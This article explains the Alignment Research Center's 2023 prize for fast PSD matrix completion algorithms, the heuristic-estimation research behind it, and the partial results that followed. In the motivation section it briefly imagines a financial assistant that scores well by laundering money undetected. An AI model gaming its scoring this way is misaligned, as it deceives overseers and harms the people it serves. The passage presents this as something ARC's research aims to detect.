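# The Alignment Research Center's matrix completion prize and its results

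## What did ARC ask, and on what terms?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In May 2023 it offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems in linear algebra, both about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Nobody solved either one, and ARC closed the contest that December with three smaller awards.

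The problems came out of ARC's search for "heuristic estimators", algorithms that make a best guess at a quantity from incomplete arguments. Solvers could understand the problems without this background if they knew some undergraduate linear algebra and a little about how computer scientists measure running time.

### Matrices with blanks

Any list of vectors gives a symmetric table M, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of vectors i and j. The diagonal holds the vectors' squared lengths. For any list of numbers v, the sum of v_i v_j M_ij over all pairs i and j, written v^T M v, equals the squared length of the weighted sum of the vectors, with weights v_i. A squared length can't be negative, so v^T M v is at least 0 for every v. Mathematicians call a symmetric matrix with this property positive semidefinite, or PSD. Conversely, every PSD matrix is the table of dot products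 of some list of vectors.

Eigenvalues measure how far a matrix falls short of being PSD. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor, which is negative if M also reverses the direction. A symmetric matrix is PSD exactly when it has no negative eigenvalues. Its smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value of v^T M v over vectors v of length 1.

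Suppose that some entries are missing. A PSD completion fills them in so that the whole matrix is PSD. Such a completion exists exactly when there is a set of vectors whose dot products match the known entries.

The smallest interesting case has three vectors a, b and c of length 1, with a·b and b·c both equal to 0.9 and a·c unknown. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the ARC paper behind the contest, use these numbers:

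| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 | x |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| c | x | 0.9 | 1 |

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so a and b are about 26 degrees apart, and so are b and c. The angle between a and c can therefore range from 0, when they coincide, to about 52 degrees, when b lies exactly halfway between them. The cosine of the doubled angle is 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, so a completion exists exactly when x lies between 0.62 and 1. This matches the determinant of the matrix, (1 − x)(x − 0.62), which is non-negative only on that interval.

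Writing 0 in the blank therefore fails. With v = (1, −2, 1), the quantity v^T M v equals −1.2 + 2x, which is −1.2 at x = 0. But this quantity should be the squared length of a − 2b + c, which cannot be negative. A better choice is 0.81, the product of the two known entries. It is the midpoint of the interval and gives the largest determinant, 0.0361. At this value, subtracting from a and c their components along b leaves two perpendicular vectors.

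Some partial matrices have no completion at all. Here are four vectors of length 1, with two of their dot products missing:

| | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | ? | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| v1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| v2 | 1 | −1 | ? | 1 |

Two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 1 must be the same vector. So u1 equals both v1 and v2, and u2 equals v1, which makes all four the same. Then u2·v2 would have to be 1, but the table has −1. No way of filling in the blanks comes close to working, because the smallest eigenvalue is at most 1 − √2, or about −0.41.

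Yet every fully known block of this table is positive semidefinite. Each known 2 by 2 block has ones on the diagonal and either 1 or −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2. No larger block is fully known, because any three of the four vectors include a pair whose dot product is missing. *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems* (Laurent, 2000) gives the general form of the example. The known entries can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each row and a line for each known off-diagonal entry. If the lines form a single closed loop, and every known entry is 1 except for a −1 on one line, no completion exists.

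Local checks can give the wrong answer only when the pattern of known entries contains a loop of this kind. Laurent recounts a theorem of Grone and colleagues for "chordal" patterns, in which every loop of four or more lines has a shortcut across it. For these patterns, a completion exists whenever all the fully known blocks are PSD. The three-vector example has no loop, so checking its two 2 by 2 blocks would have been enough to show that some x works. But ARC wanted an algorithm for any pattern, including one that an adversary had chosen to make the problem hard.

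### The two questions

ARC's announcement, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, went up on 3 May 2023. In its final wording, the two questions are these:

- **Question 1, existence of PSD completions.** The input is m entries of an n by n matrix, including the diagonal. Can an algorithm tell in time Õ(nm) whether the matrix has any real, symmetric PSD completion?
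- **Question 2, fast "approximate squaring".** The input is an n by n matrix A of real numbers and a set of m entries of AA^T, with m at least proportional to n. Can an algorithm find, in time Õ(nm), some PSD matrix that agrees with AA^T in those m entries?

The matrix AA^T contains the dot products of the rows of A. It is always PSD, so in Question 2 at least one completion exists, namely AA^T itself. The difficulty is to find a completion without computing all of AA^T. The completion doesn't have to equal AA^T. If the rows of A were the vectors a, b and c above, and the chosen entries were the diagonal and the two 0.9s, then any x from 0.62 to 1 would work, whatever the value of a·c. A solver can also compute more entries of AA^T from A, whereas in Question 1 only the m given entries are available.

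The notation Õ(nm) stands for a running time proportional to n times m, ignoring factors that grow only as powers of logarithms. The target has a simple origin. One dot product of two vectors of length n takes n multiplications, so nm is the price of computing the m chosen entries of AA^T in the first place. ARC was asking for the rest of the matrix at roughly no extra charge. (Since m is at least about n, the budget is at least about n², which is enough time to write out a full matrix.)

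The obvious alternative is to multiply A by its transpose directly. Multiplying two dense n by n matrices takes about n^ω operations, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. An algorithm running in time nm is faster only when m, the number of known entries, is below n^(ω−1). When m is larger, Question 2 is trivial because all of AA^T can be computed within the time limit.

When ARC posted the problems, the best known bound on ω was about 2.37, which put the threshold near n^1.37. In 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, improving on the previous record of 2.371177. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches the same bound. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) show that the bound holds over every field, and so for the real matrices that ARC had in mind. The threshold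 is now n^1.25. For a matrix with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the break-even point from about 170 known entries per row to about 32.

If ω were 2, as a long-standing conjecture says, the interesting range would almost disappear, and plain multiplication would come close to answering Question 2 for every m. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a 111-page preprint, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, puts ω at exactly 9/4, with a proof that is only partly machine-checked. If that proof holds, the conjecture is false, and no faster multiplication algorithm will bring the threshold below n^1.25.

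Question 1 was further from its target. It is a special case of semidefinite programming, the general problem of finding a PSD matrix that satisfies a list of linear constraints. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, estimated that treating it that way would take time of about n^ω times the square root of m. With m around n and the best bound on ω known in 2023, that is roughly n^2.87, while the target was n². He guessed that most researchers would expect n^ω to be possible, and thought that getting below it would take something fundamentally different.

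### Precision and proofs of hardness

ARC accepted approximate answers, so an algorithm could count a matrix as PSD if no eigenvalue was below −ε, for a small constant ε. In the three-vector example, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 widens the acceptable range for x from 0.62–1 to about 0.594–1.01.

Some such allowance is useful partly because, as Laurent points out, semidefinite problems with whole-number data sometimes have only irrational solutions, which a computer that stores numbers as fractions can't represent exactly. Laurent's example is a 4 by 4 matrix that is PSD only when its unknown x equals √2. Laurent knew of no completion problem with this defect, but couldn't rule one out. As of 2000, it was not clear whether the exact completion problem belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

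But the tolerance came with a demanding condition on speed. The only factors involving ε that ARC let the Õ hide were powers of the logarithm of 1/ε. Tightening ε from a thousandth to a millionth doubles that logarithm, so the running time could grow by a modest fixed factor, whereas an algorithm whose running time grows like 1/ε would take a thousand times longer. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* describes logarithmic dependence as what ARC had wanted, although Christiano had by then offered to reward something weaker on Question 1.

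A negative result could also win the prize. Complexity theorists can seldom prove outright that a task needs a certain amount of time, so they usually show that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for another task that people have tried hard to speed up without success. ARC would accept a lower bound of this sort for either question, under any hardness assumption that had already appeared in the literature. For Question 1, ARC said it would accept a proof that the task is at least as hard as either dense matrix multiplication or PSD testing, which means deciding whether a fully known matrix is PSD.

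PSD testing can serve as a benchmark for hardness even though it is just Question 1 with no blanks. With no blanks, m is n² and the target becomes n³, which ordinary Gaussian elimination meets. A prize-winning hardness proof would therefore have to deal with sparse patterns. It would show that an algorithm that settles completions quickly when m is small could also be used to test full matrices, or multiply them, faster than the best known methods allow.

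### The terms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a solution to either problem. Each offer stood for three months or until somebody solved the problem, and ARC later extended the deadline to the end of September. ARC also promised to consider smaller prizes for partial progress and for anything that helped it realise it should give up on a problem. The latter is unusual for a mathematical prize, but it fits an organisation that had to decide whether to keep working on the problems itself. Winners could publish on their own. If they didn't, and their result became a significant part of a paper, ARC would invite them to be coauthors.

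Entrants emailed their solutions to ARC. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as clear and as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the main conferences in the field. It kept the right to reject a proof that it still couldn't follow after asking for more detail. It also warned that, to save time, it might raise its standard if it received more than five proposals.

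ARC had to amend Question 1 after publication to add the condition that the known entries include the diagonal. Christiano had also posted the announcement to the online forum LessWrong, and the early text there, paulfchristiano (2023), *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, lacks this condition. A commenter asked whether a solver could still assume a known diagonal. Christiano thought so, because a missing diagonal entry could be made enormous, and its row and column would then stop mattering and could be deleted.

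Another commenter answered with a 2 by 2 matrix, whose first row is a blank and a 1 and whose second row is a 1 and a 0. Delete the first row and column, and the single entry 0 remains, which is PSD. But a 0 on the diagonal means that the second vector has length zero, and a vector of length zero can't have a dot product of 1 with anything. No number in the blank works. Christiano suggested clearing away zeros on the diagonal first, and a further counterexample, with no zeros in it, disposed of that:

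| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Here b and c both have length 1 and their dot product is 1, so they are the same vector. Therefore a can't have a dot product of 1 with one of them and 2 with the other.

Grone and colleagues had made the same mistake in a published proposition, which Laurent refuted with a 3 by 3 matrix of the same kind. Deleting the rows with unknown diagonal entries is safe if one wants a positive definite completion, for which v^T M v is strictly positive whenever v isn't zero, but it isn't safe if one wants a PSD completion.

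Christiano's shortcut does work within ARC's tolerance. With 100 in the blank of the 2 by 2 matrix, the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.01, and larger numbers bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The gap in the original wording therefore mattered only for exact answers, but Christiano still added the words about the diagonal so that people wouldn't have to deal with corner cases.

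## Why did ARC want these problems solved?

ARC wanted an algorithm that could turn partial calculations about a complicated system, such as a neural network, into sensible estimates. The matrix problems came from one of the simplest cases where ARC couldn't find such an algorithm.

### Estimating from arguments

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues defined a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formal expression Y, which stands for some number, and a set π of arguments about Y. The program outputs a best guess at Y based on those arguments, written G(Y | π) in ARC's later notation.

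*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no information about particular digits, the natural guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

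Like a proof checker, a heuristic estimator works on arguments that somebody else supplies. But a proof checker reaches a verdict only when it gets a complete proof or disproof, while a heuristic estimator always gives a number. The estimator also has to combine arguments, because a later one can overturn an earlier one. An extra argument can make the estimate less accurate, even if the argument is correct. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value over the other. The estimate of A + B + C is 0, and a proof that A = 1 moves it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

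Sampling, which means running the system on random inputs and averaging the results, also gives estimates without proof. But it would take about 2^256 samples to tell a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512. Christiano and colleagues also objected that sampling works just as well on a program whose code someone has scrambled beyond recognition, so it can't show why the answer is what it is. They considered this objection more important but harder to make precise. They wanted estimates that follow from the structure of the system, as a proof does. They admitted that their definition doesn't capture this, since a sampling program technically counts as a heuristic estimator. Banning randomness wouldn't exclude sampling, because a program could use a fixed list of random-looking inputs instead.

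The estimator needs a default for when it has no more arguments to use. The 2022 paper proposes the presumption of independence, which is to guess that the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y unless some argument connects X and Y. Number theorists reason this way about twin primes. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the first guess is that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the same default fails completely, because one of the two is always even.

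The prize depends on two more of the paper's desired properties. Linearity means that G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π) for any constants a and b. Respect for proofs means that anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above zero, whatever other arguments accompany it.

An estimator can easily have one of these properties without the other. For example, an estimator that outputs the midpoint of the proven bounds respects proofs but is not linear. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything further, it assigns 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Its estimates add up to 2, even though the four quantities always add up to 1. The best general method that Christiano and colleagues had is linear but does not respect proofs, because it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a square.

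ARC's interest in these problems comes from neural networks, which people mostly study by running them on examples. This works badly for failures too rare to appear in a test. In its summary of the 2024 paper, ARC proposes estimating the probability of such a failure from arguments about how the network works. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC adds that this shouldn't require even one sample in which the model behaves catastrophically. The other main use of such arguments is to detect when a model behaves well for an unusual reason. One would look for arguments that explain why the model scores well in training, then use only those arguments to estimate its score on a new input. If the estimated score is bad but the actual score is good, the model scored well for some other reason. ARC's example is a financial assistant that scores well in training because it makes sound decisions,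 but scores well on a new input because it launders money in a way the scoring doesn't detect.

### Two linear maps

A neural network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear steps. Appendix D.7.2 of the 2022 paper, which ARC's announcement cites as the prize's motivation, covers a simpler case with only the linear maps. The inputs z are n independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An n by n matrix A turns them into intermediate values y = Az, and a second matrix B turns those into outputs x = By. The task is to estimate the variance of each output, meaning its average squared distance from its mean.

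All the means are zero, so the covariance of two intermediate values is the average of their product. For y_j and y_k, this equals the dot product of rows j and k of A. The covariances therefore form AA^T, the matrix in ARC's second question. If v is a row of B, the corresponding output is the sum of the terms v_j y_j, and its variance is v^T AA^T v.

The variances can be computed exactly by multiplying B by A and summing the squares in each row of the product. But that requires a dense matrix multiplication, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a much faster method that takes time around n², which is linear in the number of entries in A and B. Sampling would be fast enough. Each random input takes about 2n² multiplications, and 200 inputs would typically give estimates within about 10% of each variance. The difficulty is to estimate the variances this quickly by reasoning from the entries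 of A and B instead of sampling.

Their cheap method, sparse covariance propagation, goes like this:

1. Choose m pairs (j, k). This list of pairs is the "argument" π.
2. Compute the covariance of y_j and y_k for each chosen pair, at a cost of n multiplications per pair.
3. For each output, add up v_j v_k times the covariance over the chosen pairs, and treat every other covariance as zero.

The second step takes time nm, and so does the third, since there are n outputs with about m terms each. If m is around n, the total is around n². If someone points out more pairs that matter, the method adds them to the list.

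This works well if, for example, each row of A is a small random rotation of the row before. Covariances then shrink exponentially with the distance between rows, and the pairs near the diagonal can account for nearly everything. But the method can also give impossible answers, such as a negative variance. Suppose five intermediate values each have variance 1, and the chosen pairs are the neighbours, which all have covariance 0.9. One output is the alternating sum y1 − y2 + y3 − y4 + y5. The five variances contribute 5. The two values in each neighbouring pair have opposite signs, and each of the four pairs counts twice, so the pairs contribute −2 × 4 × 0.9 = −7.2, and the estimated variance is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2.

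A variance can't be negative, but this estimate can be, and it becomes more negative as the chain gets longer. For n variables the estimate is n − 1.8(n − 1), which is −78.2 when n is 100.

### Why not just say zero?

Christiano and colleagues rejected the simple repair of replacing every negative estimate with zero, even though zero is closer to the truth than −2.2. They objected that it discards the information that went into the estimate, because −2.2 and −78.2 both become 0. Zero is also the lowest possible variance. It would require y1 + y3 + y5 to equal y2 + y4 for every input, and the covariances left out of the calculation to add up to exactly +2.2, and nothing in the calculation suggests such a coincidence.

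The simple version of this repair also breaks linearity. Let p be y1 + y3 + y5 and q be y2 + y4. The variances of p + q and p − q must add up to twice the sum of the variances of p and q. The sparse method gives variances of 12.2 for p + q, −2.2 for p − q, 3 for p and 2 for q, so both sides equal 10. Changing −2.2 to 0 raises the left side to 12.2 but leaves the right side at 10.

One could instead ignore the covariances and treat all five variables as independent, which gives the alternating sum a variance of 5. That is at least possible, but the covariances of 0.9 are evidence about the answer. ARC worried that an estimator allowed to ignore inconvenient evidence might end up having to ignore nearly all of it.

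### Filling in the blanks

ARC wanted a better guess for the missing covariances. For the chain, ARC's better guess was a covariance of 0.9^k between variables at distance k. The alternating sum then works out as follows.

| Distance between variables | Number of pairs | Covariance | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the variances) | 5 | 1 | +5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | +4.86 |
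| 3 | 2 | 0.729 | −2.916 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6561 | +1.312 |
| Total | | | 1.056 |

For the chain of 100 variables, the same filling gives about 5.8 instead of −78.2.

This is the maximum-entropy filling, which assumes as little as possible beyond the covariances already computed. Carli, Ferrante and colleagues (2011) explain in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximum-Entropy Extension of Block-Circulant Covariance Matrices* that the entropy of Gaussian variables is half the logarithm of the determinant plus a constant. The filling with the most entropy therefore has the largest determinant, which was 0.81 in the three-vector example. They also recount A. P. Dempster's discovery that the inverse of the filled matrix has zeros exactly where the original had blanks. A zero there means that the two variables are independent once all the others are fixed. So the filling extends the presumption of independence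 to variables that already have some known connections.

In the chain, this means assuming that each variable is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise with variance 0.19. Random variables can be built this way, so no combination of them can have a negative variance.

It also makes the calculation fast, because there is no need to write out the whole table. The calculation moves along the chain and keeps two numbers: the variance of the sum so far, and the covariance of that sum with the latest variable. The next variable is connected to everything earlier only through the latest one, so its covariance with the running sum is 0.9 times the stored covariance, which is enough to update both numbers. For the alternating sum, the running variance goes 1, 0.2, 1.02, 0.382, 1.056. Each output takes about n steps, so all n outputs take about n². On a tree, the calculation starts at the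 tips and merges branches where they meet, since branches are independent once the variable at the junction is fixed.

*Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation for Chordal Structures* (Fattahi, Zhang and Sojoudi, 2017) describes a recursive formula that covers every chordal pattern. Its running time grows like w³n, where w is one less than the size of the largest fully known block. For chains and trees, w is 1, so the time is proportional to n. But a chordal pattern with large known blocks can take much longer.

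Loops without shortcuts cause a different problem. In a ring of four variables with neighbouring covariances of 0.9, y1 and y3 are independent once y2 and y4 are fixed, so the missing covariance of y1 and y3 depends on that of y2 and y4, which is also missing and depends on the first. By symmetry both equal some x, with x = 1.62/(1 + x), which gives about 0.867. This example only requires solving a quadratic equation, but a big tangled pattern leads to a large system of equations that have to be solved together. Carli and colleagues had to compute such fillings numerically. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Alignment Research Center's announcement suggested an iteration that converges on the largest determinant, but a single round takes about n^ω time, which is more than ARC allowed when m is small. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether their fast method for chains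 could extend to general patterns.

### From variances to the prize

Linearity and respect for proofs together lead to ARC's second question. By linearity, the estimate of v^T AA^T v must be the sum over j and k of v_j v_k times the estimate of the (j, k) entry of AA^T. If C is the matrix of these entry estimates, the estimated variance of every output is v^T C v, with the same C each time. Respect for proofs requires C to contain the exact value of any entry of AA^T that the argument π computes exactly.

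The quantity v^T AA^T v is a squared length, so there is a short proof that it is non-negative for every v. If the estimator respects this proof for all v at once (a requirement ARC later weakened), then v^T C v is also non-negative for every v. So C is a PSD completion of the m computed entries, as the second question requires. ARC stated its early-2023 goal in the same terms, saying that the estimate should be a non-negative quadratic function of v for any A and any π.

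The first question is the yes-or-no version of the task, without A. A method that used only the entries would sometimes be given tables that no random variables could produce, and the question is whether an algorithm can recognise these tables quickly.

A solution to the second question wouldn't have given ARC a finished estimator, because any PSD completion counts, including poor guesses. In the five-variable chain, making all the odd-numbered variables identical and all the even-numbered ones identical gives the alternating sum a variance of 2.2. This completion is valid, but it assumes perfect correlations without evidence. Evaluating v^T C v from a full table is also slow, taking about n² steps for each output, so ARC would have needed C in some compact form as well, like the two running numbers for the chain. ARC said only that the questions were "very closely related" to the estimation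 problem.

Tracking every covariance prevents negative variances and slows the program by only a polynomial factor, so Christiano and colleagues expected some readers to be unconcerned about them. But the same problem occurs with higher moments, where they knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth moment of 103, where a Gaussian would have 3. If nobody has computed the sixth moment, their method sets it to 1,515 by default, and the resulting estimate for the average of (100X − X³)² is −9,085. (The paper gives −8,485 because it rounds the fourth moment to 100.) Maximum entropy doesn't help here, because no distribution with those moments has the most entropy.

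The linear case was therefore a small test of a larger idea, that one can stop a calculation at any point and still make a reasonable guess from the work done so far. Christiano and colleagues thought it should be possible to find a better estimate of the variances than zero. If it wasn't, they wrote, that would call into question some of their optimism about how such "anytime estimates" should work and why they should be possible at all.

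## What did entrants and later work find?

No entrant found an algorithm that met the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) target, and none proved that such an algorithm can't exist. When ARC closed the contest on 20 December 2023, it paid $500 for each of three partial contributions. Elad Hazan received one award for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared another for an argument about precision. Shalev Ben-David received the third for a reduction involving the gamma-2 norm.

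The baseline for Question 1 was a general solver for semidefinite programs (SDPs), whose running time Christiano had estimated at about n^ω times √m. One commenter suspected that published solvers were slower than this. Another thought the iteration that looks for the largest determinant could achieve n^ω. Christiano agreed that something like this might work, but didn't know how to limit the number of rounds to log(1/ε).

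Question 2 becomes easy if the diagonal doesn't have to match, as a commenter on ARC's LessWrong post showed. For each requested entry (i, j), the commenter's construction copies the 2 by 2 block of AA^T in rows and columns i and j into an otherwise zero n by n matrix. Each of these matrices is PSD, so their sum is too, and it has the right off-diagonal entries. This takes about nm time. But each diagonal entry is added once for every block that contains it. With the vectors a, b and c and their two dot products of 0.9, the squared length of b becomes 2 instead of 1. The hard part of Question 2 is therefore matching the dot products without making the vectors longer.

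Another commenter suggested computing extra entries of AA^T until the pattern became chordal, because chordal patterns are easy to complete. The time limit allows roughly m extra entries. Laurent notes that finding the smallest sufficient set of extra entries is NP-hard, and for some patterns even the smallest set is far too big. If each row has three known off-diagonal entries in random places, making the pattern chordal typically requires a number of entries proportional to n².

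Attempts to prove hardness also made little progress. One commenter announced that Question 1 was very likely NP-hard, but withdrew the claim after finding that the proof only worked for low-rank completions, whose vectors are confined to a few dimensions. Another argued that PSD testing can't be as hard as matrix multiplication, because each test gives only one bit of information. Learning even one bit about every entry of an n × n product would take n² tests, too many unless the matrices tested are tiny. Question 1 also has a yes-or-no answer, so a proof that it is as hard as matrix multiplication would face the same objection.

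### The argument about precision

Bagchi and Stavrianos argued that logarithmic dependence on ε would be difficult to achieve, especially for Question 1. They began with the simplest way to fill the blanks, writing zeros. If m is about n, this gives a sparse matrix (one with few nonzero entries), and the task is to decide whether its smallest eigenvalue is negative. This is equivalent to finding the largest eigenvalue of another sparse matrix, because subtracting the original matrix from a large multiple of the identity turns the smallest eigenvalue into the largest.

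Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix until the fastest-growing direction dominates. Each multiplication takes only about m operations, but if the top two eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − ε, separating them takes about 1/ε multiplications. The Lanczos method reduces this to about 1/√ε by combining all the vectors produced along the way instead of keeping only the last. With Lanczos, reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth increases the work by a factor of about 32.

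Repeated squaring has the opposite problem. It computes M², M⁴, M⁸ and so on, so that 20 squarings replace about a million multiplications by M, and the number of squarings grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. But the powers of a sparse matrix soon fill up with nonzero entries, and each squaring then takes n^ω time.

The argument matters only at high precision. With ones on the diagonal and no known entry larger than 1 in size, every eigenvalue of the zero-filled matrix lies between −n and n. The Lanczos method then needs roughly √(n/ε) steps, which is fewer than n when ε is above about 1/n. This estimate far exceeds n at tolerances like 1/n^10, which ARC's condition on ε also covered.

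Bagchi and Stavrianos said that their argument "does not prove" anything about Question 1. Zero filling can fail even when a completion exists. In the three-vector example, it gives a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.27. An algorithm also may not need to test the zero-filled matrix. For instance, if the known entries form a tree, an algorithm can determine whether a completion exists by checking the 2 by 2 blocks, which takes time proportional to n. A hardness proof would have to show how to turn any sparse matrix into a completion problem with the same answer.

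Rounding is also part of the obstacle. In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos method finishes after at most n steps, because by then its vectors span every direction it can reach. Each step takes time m, so the total is nm, whatever ε is. Kelner (2026), in *Solving Linear Systems in Õ(mn log(κ/ε)) Bit Operations*, explains why this doesn't carry over to real computers, using the closely related conjugate gradient method for solving linear equations. Storing the intermediate numbers exactly can take a number of bits proportional to n, which adds another factor of n to the running time. Rounding them can remove the guarantee that the method stops after n steps. In August 2026, *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (Amsel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) still listed the behaviour of such methods under rounding as an open question.

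For linear equations, Kelner avoided the problem by using a different method, which takes about nm times the logarithm of κ/ε. Here κ is the condition number, which for a matrix with positive eigenvalues is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Until 2020, no general method solved sparse systems faster than dense ones unless κ was small. *Solving Sparse Linear Systems Faster than Matrix Multiplication* (Peng and Vempala, 2020) introduced the first such method, but it still took longer than nm.

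To solve Ax = b, Kelner adds I/R to A, where I is the identity matrix and R is a large whole number. Multiplying by R gives RA + I, which equals the identity modulo R. Kelner can then find the solution one base-R digit at a time, with one sparse multiplication by A per digit. About n digits, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to recover the exact solution of the altered system as fractions, which is accurate enough for the original system.

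A textbook technique called inverse iteration extends this to eigenvalues. It starts with a number s known to be below the smallest eigenvalue of M, so that M − sI has only positive eigenvalues. Repeatedly solving equations in M − sI, with each solution as the next right-hand side, amplifies the direction of the smallest eigenvalue. After about log n solves, this gives an estimate of the gap between s and the smallest eigenvalue. The estimate is at most twice the true gap and, up to small errors, no less than it. Raising s by a quarter of the estimate keeps s below the smallest eigenvalue and shrinks the gap by at least about a quarter. The number of rounds therefore grows like log(1/ε), and each round takes about nm time.

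Kelner's solver makes it possible to test whether a sparse matrix is PSD within ARC's time limit and with the dependence on ε that ARC wanted. This removes the obstacle that Bagchi and Stavrianos described, but Question 1 remains unsolved because the zero-filled matrix may be the wrong one to test.

Their doubts about methods that only multiply vectors by the matrix were still reasonable. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) proves that such methods need at least about ¼√κ log(1/ε) multiplications to solve positive definite systems in general. But n multiplications are enough to read off every column of an n×n matrix, so the bound can't rule out methods that use n or more. ARC's time limit allows about n multiplications, and Kelner's algorithm uses roughly that many.

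### The gamma-2 norm

The Alignment Research Center credits Ben-David with "a reduction to computing the gamma 2 norm" but gives no details. The norm has a simple connection with Question 1, though his reduction may not have used it.

Any rectangular table B can be written as dot products, B_ij = x_i·y_j, with a vector x_i for each row and a vector y_j for each column. The gamma-2 norm, γ₂(B), is the smallest possible value of the length of the longest x times the length of the longest y, over all such choices of vectors.

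Suppose a partial matrix has rows in two groups, with ones on the diagonal, a known block B of dot products between the groups, and blanks everywhere else. It has a completion exactly when γ₂(B) is at most 1. A completion gives vectors of length 1 whose dot products are the entries of B, so γ₂(B) can't exceed 1. Conversely, if γ₂(B) is at most 1, the entries of B are dot products of vectors that can be scaled so that none is longer than 1. Each vector shorter than 1 can get an extra coordinate of its own to bring its length up to 1. No two vectors share an extra coordinate, so the dot products in B stay the same.

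The four-vector table in ARC's setting has this form, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in B. Using the rows of B as the x vectors and the rows of the identity matrix as the y vectors gives lengths of √2 and 1, so the norm γ₂(B) is at most √2. It also can't be lower. For any vectors u1, u2, v1 and v2 of length 1, the sum u1·v1 + u1·v2 + u2·v1 − u2·v2 is at most the length of v1 + v2 plus the length of v1 − v2. The squares of those lengths add up to 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. If γ₂(B) were some t below √2, vectors of length 1 could produce the table B/t, and the sum would be 4/t, which is more than 2√2.

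The norm also measures how far the best completion falls short of being positive semidefinite. For such a table, the best completion has a smallest eigenvalue of 1 − γ₂(B), which is about −0.41 here. ARC's tolerance of ε for the eigenvalues is therefore the same as a tolerance of ε for the norm.

An algorithm for Question 1 could compute the norm by testing different values of t to narrow down the smallest t for which B/t has a completion. If B is square, m is about n²/4, so ARC's target amounts to n³. Christiano's estimate for a general SDP solver would be about n^3.25.

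### A weaker target

When ARC extended the deadline, it also offered to reward a weaker result on Question 1. Christiano now strongly suspected that the version with logarithmic dependence on ε had no solution. He would accept an algorithm that ran in time of order mn/ε and only had to distinguish partial matrices with no PSD completion from those with a completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least ε times its largest.

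In the three-vector example, writing 0.9 in the blank gives eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8. The ratio of smallest to largest is 1/28, so an algorithm run with ε = 0.01 would have to answer yes. But if two vectors of length 1 have a known dot product of 1, they must be identical, and every completion has a zero eigenvalue. The algorithm could then give either answer, even if a completion exists.

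Bagchi and Stavrianos had discussed a relaxation of this kind with Christiano and were somewhat optimistic about it. Christiano, however, didn't expect any new submission to win a prize and advised people against starting work on the problem. By December he guessed that polynomial dependence on ε was possible, but that even this would be challenging.

### Angell's algorithm

Three weeks after the contest closed, Rico Angell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst posted algorithms for both questions with polynomial dependence on ε. In *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, Angell (2024) treats each question as a semidefinite program and works mainly with its dual, which searches for proofs that no completion exists.

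Such a proof is a PSD matrix Y that has zeros wherever the original has blanks and gives a negative sum when each known entry is multiplied by the matching entry of Y and the results are added. A negative sum rules out a PSD completion because, if one existed, the sum would equal the sum of the entrywise products of two PSD matrices, which is never negative. For the four-vector table, one such Y has √2 on the diagonal, −1 where the known off-diagonal entry is 1, and 1 where it is −1. The sum is then 4√2 − 8, or about −2.34.

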